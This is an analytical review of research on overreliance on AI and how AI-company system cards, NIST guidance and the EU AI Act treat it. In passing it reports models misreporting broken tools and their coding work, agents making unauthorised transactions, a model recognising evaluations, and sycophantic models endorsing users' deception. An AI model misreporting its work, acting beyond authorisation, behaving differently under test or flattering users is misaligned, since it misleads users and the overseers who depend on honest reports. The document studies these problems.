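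### What the card left out

Whatever its sources, the card's account of overreliance contains much less than the older research did. Some omissions were inevitable in under 500 words, but they matter where the missing material would have changed OpenAI's advice.

The distinction between omission and commission errors is one such loss. OpenAI writes about mistakes that users fail to notice, without separating false statements from missing ones. Its main remedy within the model is hedging, or adding phrases that express doubt or caution. A model can hedge about a case it cites, but hedging does little about omissions because the model can't attach a caveat to an overturned ruling it never mentions.

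The distinction wouldn't have taken much space. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes in one sentence that people overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and also act on its incorrect advice. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a short set of instructions for sorting AI incidents lists blindly following recommendations separately from becoming inattentive.

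The card also leaves out attention. OpenAI attributes the lack of vigilance to people's trust in the model. Parasuraman and Manzey gave attention the central role in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. OpenAI's account doesn't cover an assistant who knows that one case in ten is invented but is interrupted by a ringing phone. This omission also affects the remedies, because better documentation does little to help a person who has no time to check.

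The GPT-4 system card partly covers the specificity of trust. The tax lawyer who trusts the model's employment cases has too little of what Lee and See called functional specificity, a problem the card's section on hallucinations describes quite well. OpenAI also asks developers who build on GPT-4 to document their systems' capabilities and limitations in detail, which could show users which kinds of request the model handles less reliably. But it suggests telling users only, in general terms, to evaluate outputs critically.

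The system card reports no measurements of overreliance either. OpenAI measured how often the model was wrong. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding one kind of hallucination and 29 points higher at avoiding another. On TruthfulQA, a test with questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%, so the error rate fell from about 70% to about 40%. If checking an answer always caught its errors, more errors would get through only if the share of unchecked answers grew by more than 75%, for example from 40% to over 70%. OpenAI reports nothing about how much people checked, so we can't tell from its figures whether its own warning about more truthful models applied to GPT-4.

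The last loss is the call to test remedies. The Codex paper, written by OpenAI's own researchers, called for experiments on how to keep users vigilant. The 2023 GPT-4 system card lists documentation as an existing remedy and doesn't repeat that call. It also recommends that developers stress the importance of critical evaluation, though similar instructions did little for Skitka's students. Using a chatbot differs from taking part in a flight simulation, as those students did, but their result is a good reason to test the advice before depending on it.

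OpenAI writes that reducing overreliance requires several defences. Elsewhere in the card, it mentions plans for experiments on how access to models changes workers' performance on complex tasks. These experiments could provide the comparison with unaided work that the overreliance section lacks.

### Refusals and steerability as remedies

OpenAI also proposes remedies with no clear equivalent in the older research. It says it trained GPT-4 to refuse forbidden requests more strictly and accept harmless ones more readily, partly so that users would not disregard its refusals.

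The link between this remedy and overreliance isn't obvious. Refusing to help someone build a weapon prevents what system cards call misuse, whereas a request for ten court cases breaks no rule. The best argument for the remedy is an analogy with false alarms. If a model often refuses harmless requests, users learn to ignore refusals and rephrase their requests until it complies. If it refuses only for good reasons, they may take refusals seriously, including when the model declines because it can't do the task well.

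That argument is reasonable but covers only a small part of the problem, since people who overrely on a model typically receive an answer and believe it. As evidence, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but this figure measures how often the model refused and doesn't show whether users respected the refusals.

OpenAI's instructions for grading answers to medical and legal questions are a more relevant part of the training. They reward a disclaimer that the model is not a professional, conditional wording such as "you could", and advice to consult someone qualified. They penalise specific drug doses and language that tells the user what to do. A user who followed the advice to see a lawyer would be fairly well protected.

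But these caveats depend on the subject of the question, not on how likely the answer is to be wrong. An answer citing a real case would carry the same disclaimer as one citing an invented case. Users would soon learn that the disclaimer doesn't help them tell good answers from bad, and could reasonably start to skip it. OpenAI itself writes that users might pay less attention to hedging over time, but it doesn't connect that prediction to its own grading instructions.

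The other remedy is "enhanced steerability", OpenAI's term for GPT-4's improved ability to infer what users want without carefully written instructions. OpenAI presents this as addressing both overreliance and under-reliance, but doesn't explain how. It could plausibly reduce under-reliance, because people who get useful answers sooner are less likely to give up on the model. It's harder to see how it would reduce overreliance. A model that infers what users want may seem more competent in general, which would tend to make people check its answers less.

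### The unpublished studies of hedging

The most original claim in the section is that hedging might make overreliance worse. OpenAI writes that "some of our early studies" suggest that users come to trust the model because it seems cautious. It doesn't say how many people took part, what they did or what the results were.

The idea is plausible, and older research on warnings helps explain it. In Meyer's terms, a hedge works like an alarm and a confident answer works like the alarm's silence. A user who believes that the model hedges whenever it is unsure has a reason to be less careful with its confident answers.

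Useful hedges can still lead a user to miss more errors, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and a user checks 70 answers at random and finds every error among them. On average, the user misses six wrong answers. The model then starts to hedge on 30 answers, including 12 of the wrong ones, and the user checks only those 30. Now the user misses eight. The hedges are informative, since 40% of the hedged answers are wrong and only about 11% of the others are. The user misses more errors because they check less than half as many answers. If they still checked 70, made up of the 30 hedged answers and 40 of the others, they would miss only three or four on average.

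Passi and colleagues reviewed research in which expressions of uncertainty *reduced* overreliance. These findings can be reconciled with OpenAI's account if "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the answer it comes with, but makes them less careful about answers that come without it. An experiment that looked only at hedged answers would detect only the first effect.

Without a published method or results, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its studies found this effect or something much vaguer. "Early studies" could mean a controlled experiment with hundreds of people or a few conversations with testers. The claim is therefore evidence that OpenAI was studying its own users, but very weak evidence about what hedging does.

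### When many people rely on one model

The card's section on how GPT-4 interacts with other systems contains another idea about reliance, one that goes beyond the older experiments. OpenAI imagines several banks that all use GPT-4 to think about risks in the economy. Because the model gives them similar answers, their decisions may become correlated, which could create a new risk to the whole financial system.

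The early experiments mostly studied one person or a small crew with one machine, and judged whether those people made more errors. In OpenAI's example, every bank could be relying on the model appropriately, since the model might be better than the bank's own analysts and so reduce its expected errors. The danger is that when the model is wrong, all the banks are wrong together. Counting how often each user accepts a wrong answer would not detect this.

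OpenAI offers the example as a possibility, without data, and banks could always make the same mistake by reading the same forecasts. The example is still a useful addition, and the cockpit and clinical experiments would not have suggested it so directly.

### How well each explanation fits

The most charitable explanation for the single citation is that OpenAI followed normal practice. The section is short, and a reader who wanted the original studies could look for them in Microsoft's review. Few people would expect a product safety report to give the history of every idea. WebGPT's researchers did much the same in 2021, citing a review of automation bias instead of the experiments behind it.

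This explains the sentence that has the citation, but not why the other claims have none, or why OpenAI doesn't indicate that the problem is older than language models. Jessica Newman and Irene Solaiman also had only a few paragraphs for overreliance in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), published three months after the card. They used a single clause to call overreliance on automation "a long-studied problem", with a citation, and gave a separate source for automation bias. But their paper surveys existing work, which a system card has less reason to do.

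Another reading is that OpenAI kept the conclusions of the older research and dropped the mechanisms. This fits the text well, since the card includes the loss of vigilance, the loss of skills and the danger of a mostly reliable machine, but omits competing tasks, the two kinds of error and the disappointing results of tests of remedies. Ideas often lose these details as they pass from experiments to reviews, and from reviews to colleagues. WebGPT's citation shows that the conclusions were available inside the company.

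The surviving ideas are too general to support this reading strongly. OpenAI's section on overreliance doesn't use the terms "automation bias", "complacency" or "omission error". It does use "underreliance" and "vigilant", but the first is an obvious counterpart to "overreliance" and the second is ordinary English. If the section derives from human factors research, it has lost so much of the detail that it is hard to distinguish from common sense.

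OpenAI may also have learned much of this from its own models and users. It had offered models to outside developers since 2020 and ChatGPT to the public since November 2022, and it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. While testing WebGPT, its researchers found that the people they paid to judge answers had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. They could have learned from this, without reading Bainbridge, that mistakes are hard to detect. The studies of hedging also seem to be OpenAI's own.

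Deployment provided little evidence for some of the other claims. OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, but users can only flag errors they notice. Overreliance mostly involves errors that nobody flags, so a company can collect many complaints without learning how often people accept wrong answers. Skill loss would have been even harder to observe, because ChatGPT had been public for less than four months when the card came out, and OpenAI reports no measurements of anyone's skills.

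The seven claims therefore probably have different origins. The card cites Microsoft's review for the claim that users verify less as trust grows, so by the standard above this claim draws on earlier research indirectly. OpenAI most likely reached the claim about hedging through its own studies. It could have learned from experience that mistakes are hard to spot, though Microsoft's review may have covered that too. The claims about lost skills and about more capable or more truthful models look most like restated conclusions. The Codex and WebGPT papers had already made versions of the argument about better models, and WebGPT had supported its version with a clinical review that the card leaves out. The claim about lost skills has no such traceable source, and the writers could have taken it from a colleague, a newspaper or their own experience.

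## How the meaning of reliance changed in later system cards

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI used "overreliance" to mean trusting a model too much and so missing its mistakes. Seventeen months later, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) discussed reliance under the heading "Anthropomorphization and Emotional Reliance". Anthropomorphizing a machine means treating it as if it were human. GPT-4o could hold a spoken conversation with hardly any delay, and OpenAI was concerned that people would form a bond with it.

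### The attached user and the indifferent user

Emotional reliance and overreliance can each occur without the other. A widower might talk to a model every evening and miss it badly if it disappeared, yet look up everything it tells him about his heart medicine. He relies on the model emotionally but accepts almost none of its errors. An office analyst with no attachment to the model might paste its figures into reports without reading them, and so accept every error they contain.

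The widower and the analyst need different remedies. A reminder to take a break and call a friend might help the widower, but it would not make the analyst's reports more accurate. Links to sources might help the analyst, but the widower already finds his own sources.

Overreliance is also easier to judge than reliance on a model for company, at least for factual questions, because the answer is either right or wrong. A conversation can't be checked that way, and whether someone spends too much time talking to a model depends largely on what that time replaces. OpenAI acknowledges this when it writes that relationships with a model might benefit lonely people but could also affect healthy relationships.

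The widower's attachment to the model and how much he checks its answers may still be connected. Lee and See thought feeling was the most important route to trust, so he might check less as he grows fonder of the model. A researcher would have to measure the two separately to find out, which is a good reason not to call both "reliance".

### GPT-4o and its human-like voice

The GPT-4o card discusses the acceptance of errors in only two sentences. OpenAI writes that hallucinations misinform users and can lead to misplaced trust. It adds that a human-like voice may make this worse, producing "increasingly miscalibrated trust". The rest of the section is mostly about attachment. Some early testers used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together."

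Near the end, OpenAI warns that a model which completes tasks and remembers details about its user creates a potential for "over-reliance and dependence". It cites a 2023 article by Pentina, Guo and Fan on whether engagement with chatbots leads to psychological dependence. In the GPT-4 card, the only source on overreliance was Microsoft's review, which was about accepting wrong outputs. OpenAI had therefore kept the word but cited research on a different subject to support it.

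None of the card's 60 references is to Lee and See, or to any experiment on automation bias or complacency, although "miscalibrated trust" sounds like their language. For its claims about trust, OpenAI cites a study of references that ChatGPT had invented, a paper on ChatGPT's legal and ethical problems, a study of how voice quality affects decisions, and a handbook chapter on social signals in speech. These are sensible sources for a model that speaks. The phrase "miscalibrated trust" is weak evidence that OpenAI drew on the older research, because researchers who study computer interfaces had been using it for years.

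At least one contributor to the GPT-4o card had a direct connection to a paper that discussed the older research. Lama Ahmad is an author of *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, in which Newman and Solaiman called overreliance on automation a long-studied problem. OpenAI cites the paper, but for other matters, such as models working less well for people with some accents. This connection doesn't show that anyone used the older research when writing about reliance.

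The evidence from human users is also limited. OpenAI reports what some testers said, but not how many said it, how long they had used the model, or whether they believed its mistakes. Testers, whose job is to probe the model, may also talk to it differently from people who use it at home.

OpenAI could run experiments on people, and did so to study other risks. To test whether GPT-4o's voice was persuasive, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people. A conversation with the model shifted their political opinions 65% as much as a conversation with a human did, and the effect was close to zero a week later. In a test of biological risk, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from either the internet or a model.

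That design has most of what an experiment on overreliance needs. The researchers would only have to include questions that the model gets wrong, and compare how often people with and without the model give its wrong answers. The most likely reason they didn't is that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its procedure for tracking catastrophic risks) required it to evaluate persuasion and biological threats, but not overreliance.

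### Emotional reliance becomes a benchmark

In its February card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) says its safety evaluations covered harmfulness, resistance to attempts to get around the rules, hallucinations and bias. It does not list reliance of either kind. Internal testers found the model "warm, intuitive, and natural", and OpenAI adds that the model knows when to offer advice and when to simply listen.

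The GPT-4.5 card presents warmth as an improvement, whereas six months earlier OpenAI had treated human-like conversation as a possible source of misplaced trust. Both views are reasonable. People in distress presumably prefer a warm reply, but a pleasant manner is also the kind of surface feature that Lee and See warned about. Testers' impressions of that warmth don't show how it affected whether people checked the model's answers.

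In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT should recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI says this work reduced responses that fell short of its standard by 65% to 80%. The change may have helped users, but the figure describes the model's replies and doesn't measure how attached users were before or after it.

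OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which the model held long conversations with simulated users designed to draw out bad replies. Each reply affects what the simulated user does next. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, whereas earlier tests scored only the final reply of a fixed dialogue. Astra scored better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

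A model can score well per message even when many of its conversations contain a bad message. Suppose, using invented figures, that 97% of messages comply and each conversation contains 20 messages. If the bad messages are scattered at random, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so nearly half of the conversations contain at least one bad message. If the bad messages cluster in a few conversations, far fewer users encounter any, but those users encounter many. The average is the same in both cases, but clustering would probably be worse for a vulnerable person.

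Simulated users let testers see how the model responds without steering a distressed person into a harmful conversation. The tests also usefully check whether the model encourages exclusive relationships or dependency, which OpenAI wants it to avoid. For users under 18, OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

However, a model can follow all those rules and still have a user who depends on it. Every evening it might recommend that the widower call his daughter, and he might agree and keep talking to the model. The tests measure whether a model *encourages* emotional reliance, but not whether users become emotionally reliant. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it intended to study that further, and it may well have done so outside its system cards.

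| OpenAI document | Accepting wrong answers | Emotional reliance | Research or expertise behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o card, August 2024 | Two sentences on misplaced trust | Discussion and testers' remarks, but no measurement | Studies of chatbots, voices and trust |
| GPT-4.5 card, February 2025 | Hallucination rate of the model | Not among the listed safety evaluations | None on reliance in its hallucination tests |
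| GPT-5 addendum, October 2025 | Outside its stated subject | Benchmark of the model's replies | More than 170 mental health experts |
| GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | Tests of the model's errors and honesty | Conversations with simulated users | None cited in its sections on emotional reliance and hallucinations |

### Why an error rate cannot measure reliance

These cards mostly leave out overreliance itself. The closest tests they include check whether the model makes errors or misleads its users. These tests are useful because a user can't accept an error the model doesn't make, but they don't measure how many of the model's errors a user accepts.

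OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people, and reports a hallucination rate of 19%, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. If the widower and the analyst each asked GPT-4.5 100 such questions, each would receive about 19 invented answers. The widower, who looks everything up, would accept none of them, and the analyst would accept all 19. Their overreliance rates would be 0% and 100%, although the model's hallucination rate would be the same for both. A suspicious user who asked GPT-4o 100 questions and caught nine in ten of its invented answers would accept about five. That is far fewer than the analyst would accept from GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4o hallucinates more often.

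The PersonQA results also suggest that a model's behaviour might affect how much people check its answers in ways that its error rate doesn't measure. An earlier OpenAI model, o1, had a hallucination rate of 20%, nearly the same as GPT-4.5's, but it answered only 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-4.5. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right answer nor an invented one about 25% of the time, presumably because it declined to answer, while GPT-4.5 did so only 3% of the time. A model that nearly always answers is more useful, but it gives people fewer reminders that it has limits. The effect on checking is a guess that only an experiment with users could test.

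OpenAI tested Astra on real ChatGPT conversations in which people had reported a factual error. It measured how often Astra repeated the reported error and how often it made any error, and found that both rates fell substantially. The examples are realistic, but like the flagged answers OpenAI collected for GPT-4, they leave out errors that nobody noticed. If training removes mostly the errors that people report, the remaining ones may be harder to notice on average, even though there are fewer of them.

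### Honesty tests and requests for approval

Some of the Astra tests come closer to the older concern with supervision. OpenAI writes that a model that misrepresents its work makes it harder for people to supervise it. One test gives the model a task that would normally need a search, but with a broken search tool, and checks whether its final message reports the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report it ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to tempt the models, Sol also made misleading statements about its work four times as often as Astra.

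Unlike a standard disclaimer, an honest admission gives the user a reason to check at the right moment. But it helps only if someone reads it, and the tests don't cover what happens after the model's final message.

The same problem arises when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks such as sending messages or buying things for a user. OpenAI gives its agents a *confirmation policy*, which sets out when to pause for the user's approval. OpenAI tested the models in simulated workplaces with and without this policy.

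| Share of tests with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any kind, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy made a big difference to Sol, especially for transactions. Part of that safety gain presumably depends on a person reading each request before approving it. Going by the complacency experiments, someone who has approved 200 sensible purchases may not look closely at the next one, and some of the difference between 38.0% and 7.4% could disappear. Astra depends on the policy much less, but its requests are more often sensible, so the user also has less reason to read them.

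### Wellbeing, sycophancy and expert users at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports on *user wellbeing*, which it also measures through the model. It evaluated how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled requests that touched on wellbeing, among other subjects. It found that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 responded to such prompts similarly to earlier models.

In a separate account of its work on wellbeing, Anthropic focuses on conversations about suicide and self-harm and on *sycophancy*, which it defines as the tendency of some models to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful.

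Sycophancy is related to overreliance but differs from it. Suppose the legal assistant already believes, wrongly, that an old precedent still stands, and the model agrees. The case counts towards the overreliance rate because the assistant has accepted a wrong output. But it doesn't affect either part of Schemmer's measure, because both the assistant and the model were wrong from the start. The model's agreement still does harm, because the assistant has lost a chance to be corrected and may now feel surer. A less sycophantic model would correct the assistant more often, though the assistant could still ignore the correction.

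In November 2026, Anthropic released its newest flagship as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found they communicate more clearly than their predecessors. Clearer answers should be easier to check, but they could also be easier to believe without checking, and testers' opinions of the writing can't show which effect is larger.

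The system card for these models does describe an exercise with human participants. According to the passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 32 people worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days.

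Here reliance means needing a tool to get a job done, which is another ordinary sense of the word and need not be bad. But the exercise also comes close to testing overreliance. Anthropic found that the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. No report had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants relied on the model too much if they repeated its inflated claims, but not if they noticed the problems and ran out of time to fix them. To tell which happened, graders would have to compare the model's suggestions with what each participant kept, and ideally with the work of similar people who had no model. The quoted results don't include this comparison, which isn't surprising because the purpose was to assess biological risk.

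Another weakness of testing the model alone is that it may recognise the tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An automated audit linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If a model treats simulated users more carefully than real ones, its scores for wellbeing or emotional reliance will be too high. cheema notes that the card establishes neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

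### Automation bias in law and official guidance

Government documents kept more of the older vocabulary. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidance called the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. One of the 12 risks it lists, "Human-AI Configuration", covers automation bias, over-reliance, aversion to algorithms, inappropriate anthropomorphizing and emotional entanglement.

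NIST's generative AI risk profile puts over-reliance and emotional entanglement under one heading, "Human-AI Configuration", but names them separately. The heading also includes algorithmic aversion, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. NIST lists *confabulation*, its term for hallucination, as a separate risk, which distinguishes a model producing a false answer from a person accepting it.

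The European Union's AI Act puts the term "automation bias" into law. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act defines as the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output. The Act's definition is broader than Mosier and Skitka's.

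The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, already contained the term, before ChatGPT existed. Its drafters were thinking largely about systems that advise officials, employers and doctors, which resemble the decision aids in the older experiments. A law about oversight also has to cover the person using the machine. The tests in system cards usually leave that person out, and the simplest reason may be that a system card describes a model.

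Most everyday use of a chatbot falls outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret the law. The legal assistant that lists cases for a law firm would not normally count as high-risk, but a similar tool sold to courts for judges' research generally would.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as the one in courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

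People can be aware of automation bias and still show it, which is an obvious objection to Article 14. A developer might try to meet the awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, much as an AI company can tell users to evaluate answers critically. The experiments only partly support the objection. Teaching Skitka's crews about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, though it didn't eliminate them or measurably reduce omissions. Article 14 also requires more than awareness, and the ability to understand and override a system may matter more in practice.

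When a system identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces on camera, the Act also bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Skitka's experiment found no significant benefit from a second crew member, but those pairs worked together, and checking separately could make a real difference. Suppose each reviewer accepts 40% of false matches. Both would accept only 16% if their mistakes were independent, but the figure could stay close to 40% if both tended to accept the same false matches because the machine had proposed them.

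## Whether the older findings hold for language models

The AI Act applies a term from cockpit research to AI in general, although the experiments behind the term used machines very unlike a chatbot. Carrying their findings over to language models depends on four premises:

- Users can check the machine's output against independent evidence.
- The machine's reliability is stable enough for users to learn it from experience.
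- Errors are distinct events, so each output is either right or wrong.
- The machine does not adapt to its user.

Skitka's flight simulation satisfied all four premises. The gauges were always accurate, the aid failed on 12 of 100 events, each failure was a missing or wrong message, and the messages did not depend on what the student thought. Each premise fails to some degree for language models, but an older finding can still be useful. It may understate the problem, overstate it, or concern something that has no counterpart in a chat window.

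### Checking without a gauge

Checking a language model's answer can take more work than checking the automated aid in Skitka's experiments. The students in those experiments could check an instruction by glancing at another part of the screen, whereas someone who asks a language model whether a precedent supports an argument has to read the precedent to check the answer.

Students in the cockpit experiments followed 65% of wrong instructions, even though a check took one glance. People may follow even more when a check takes an hour, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests, so the cockpit experiments probably understate how often people accept a language model's errors. The clinical experiments are a closer match, because checking a diagnosis was hard. But a long check is less likely to be worth the effort, so a high acceptance rate is weaker evidence of bias when checking takes a long time.

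Links to sources could help people judge whether a model's answer is right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with the help of a fictional model called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its replies included an explanation, three links, both, or neither.

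| Theta's reply | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 people never opened a link. Although the links were real and mostly accurate, people who opened one when Theta was wrong still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open any.

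Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so many participants would have made the same mistakes without Theta. The figure of 78.2% therefore doesn't show how much harm Theta did. The differences between the rows are better evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned the types of reply to the questions.

A citation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors with CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers. The doctors answered each exam question alone, saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

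In cases where a doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, doctors who saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought a source supported CORA kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. The doctors judged the support themselves, so some may have been persuaded by the answer first and then read the source as supporting it. Even so, a source that the model selects is a less independent check than a gauge wired to an engine.

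It is also hard to tell how much people check from their own accounts. In a small study that Kim and colleagues ran first, 16 people thought aloud in front of a researcher, and the rate of opening sources was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment. The settings differed in other ways, but people probably check more when someone is watching.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a 2025 survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 319 knowledge workers about their use of AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. This fits the balance of trust and self-confidence that Lee and Moray found in their simulated plant. But the results call for caution because they depend on what workers remembered and chose to report, and Mosier's pilots sincerely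 remembered warning signs that had never appeared.

### Learning how reliable a model is

Lee and See expected people to adjust their trust as they watched a machine perform. This is hard to do with a language model because it can be excellent at one request and poor at the next, and the requests it handles poorly are often not the ones people consider hard. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, mention people who assume that a language model must be good at maths because it is a computer program.

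In research on complacency, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored automation better when its reliability varied. A language model's uneven performance might therefore keep its users alert, but only if they notice the failures.

Experiments that Shaw and Nave reported in January 2026 suggest that people often don't notice when a language model's answer is wrong. In the first, 359 people solved seven puzzles designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. About two-thirds of them could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others.

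People without the model solved 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People who could consult it solved 71.0% when its advice was correct and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 79.8% of its faulty advice. They were also 12 percentage points more confident than people working alone, and those who received more faulty answers were not significantly less confident.

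Some of that 79.8% is people's own error, because over half of the unaided answers were also wrong and the model's faulty answer was the one most people find tempting. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm.

In another of the experiments, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the faulty advice, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and were slightly more willing to follow correct advice. They had learned from the feedback, or at least tried harder, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because the same people got both the money and the feedback.

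The improvement looks smaller when compared with how well these people did without the model. Those given money and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles on their own and 45.5% with faulty advice, a loss of 19 percentage points. The others fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, a loss of 12 points. The motivated group rejected more bad advice, but they could also solve more puzzles on their own, so there were more puzzles on which bad advice could mislead them.

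The older finding that variable reliability keeps people watching for errors is probably too reassuring for language models, because everyday users are seldom told whether each answer was right. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the study's puzzles demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but do not fully represent how people use AI. A lawyer who meets the same kind of error every week, for example, may well learn to look for it.

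The experiments also tested time pressure, on which there is little evidence. A 30-second limit made people less accurate, but it did not make them noticeably more likely to follow faulty advice. They followed 72.3% of it with the limit and 74.6% without.

### Answers that are partly wrong

A language model's output can be partly correct, whereas an aid that announces an engine fire is either right or wrong. A legal memo from a model, for example, can state the law correctly but give the wrong date for a ruling and omit an exception. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of overreliance used multiple-choice questions, which avoid the problem of partly correct answers.

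A model's error rate depends heavily on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. Suppose a model makes ten claims per answer and each claim has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the answers are entirely right. The error rate is then 5% for claims and about 40% for answers. The choice of unit also affects what counts as overreliance. A user who deletes one false claim and keeps another has over-relied if researchers count claims, but not if they count answers.

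An overreliance rate from an older experiment is therefore almost no use for predicting overreliance in written work, though the behaviour behind it is still recognisable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a model whose replies contained planted misinformation. Those who relied on it most tended not to read the task carefully and to copy whole paragraphs. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway, which suggests that failing to notice errors wasn't always the problem.

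*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes judging open-ended work by its outcome. Overreliance would then mean relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted. This definition works for questions with no answer key, but it also treats bad luck as overreliance. Someone who follows a model's sensible career advice and then loses the job in a merger would count as having over-relied.

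Where possible, it seems better to plant errors and count how many remain in the finished work, because this restores the distinct events that the older measures require. Researchers could test omissions in the same way, by deleting a fact that the user needs. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models really make.

### A machine that agrees with its user

Unlike cockpit alarms, language models often give answers that suit the user's opinion. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments, the 1,604 participants trusted the more agreeable model more, rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again.

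Both the clinical researchers' count of harmful switches and Schemmer's measure miss cases where a model agrees with a user's own mistake. If a developer made a model more sycophantic, harmful switches could fall even as users lost more chances to be corrected. An evaluator who relied on these older measures would therefore underestimate the harm from such agreement.

An AI system that agrees with people's mistakes can also make them less likely to accept correct advice from another source. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with two AI systems that could disagree with each other. When one system confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other's correct advice 64.5% of the time.

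The effect may grow with use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. After three weeks in one of them, users of a sycophantic model were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. Most people who could choose a style preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

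These studies mostly concern personal advice, which often has no right answer to accept or reject, so they show more about emotional reliance than about overreliance. But they reveal a new commercial incentive, because a company may gain customers by making a chatbot that agrees with its users, whereas airlines have no reason to buy an autopilot that agrees with the pilot.

### Physicians given faulty advice

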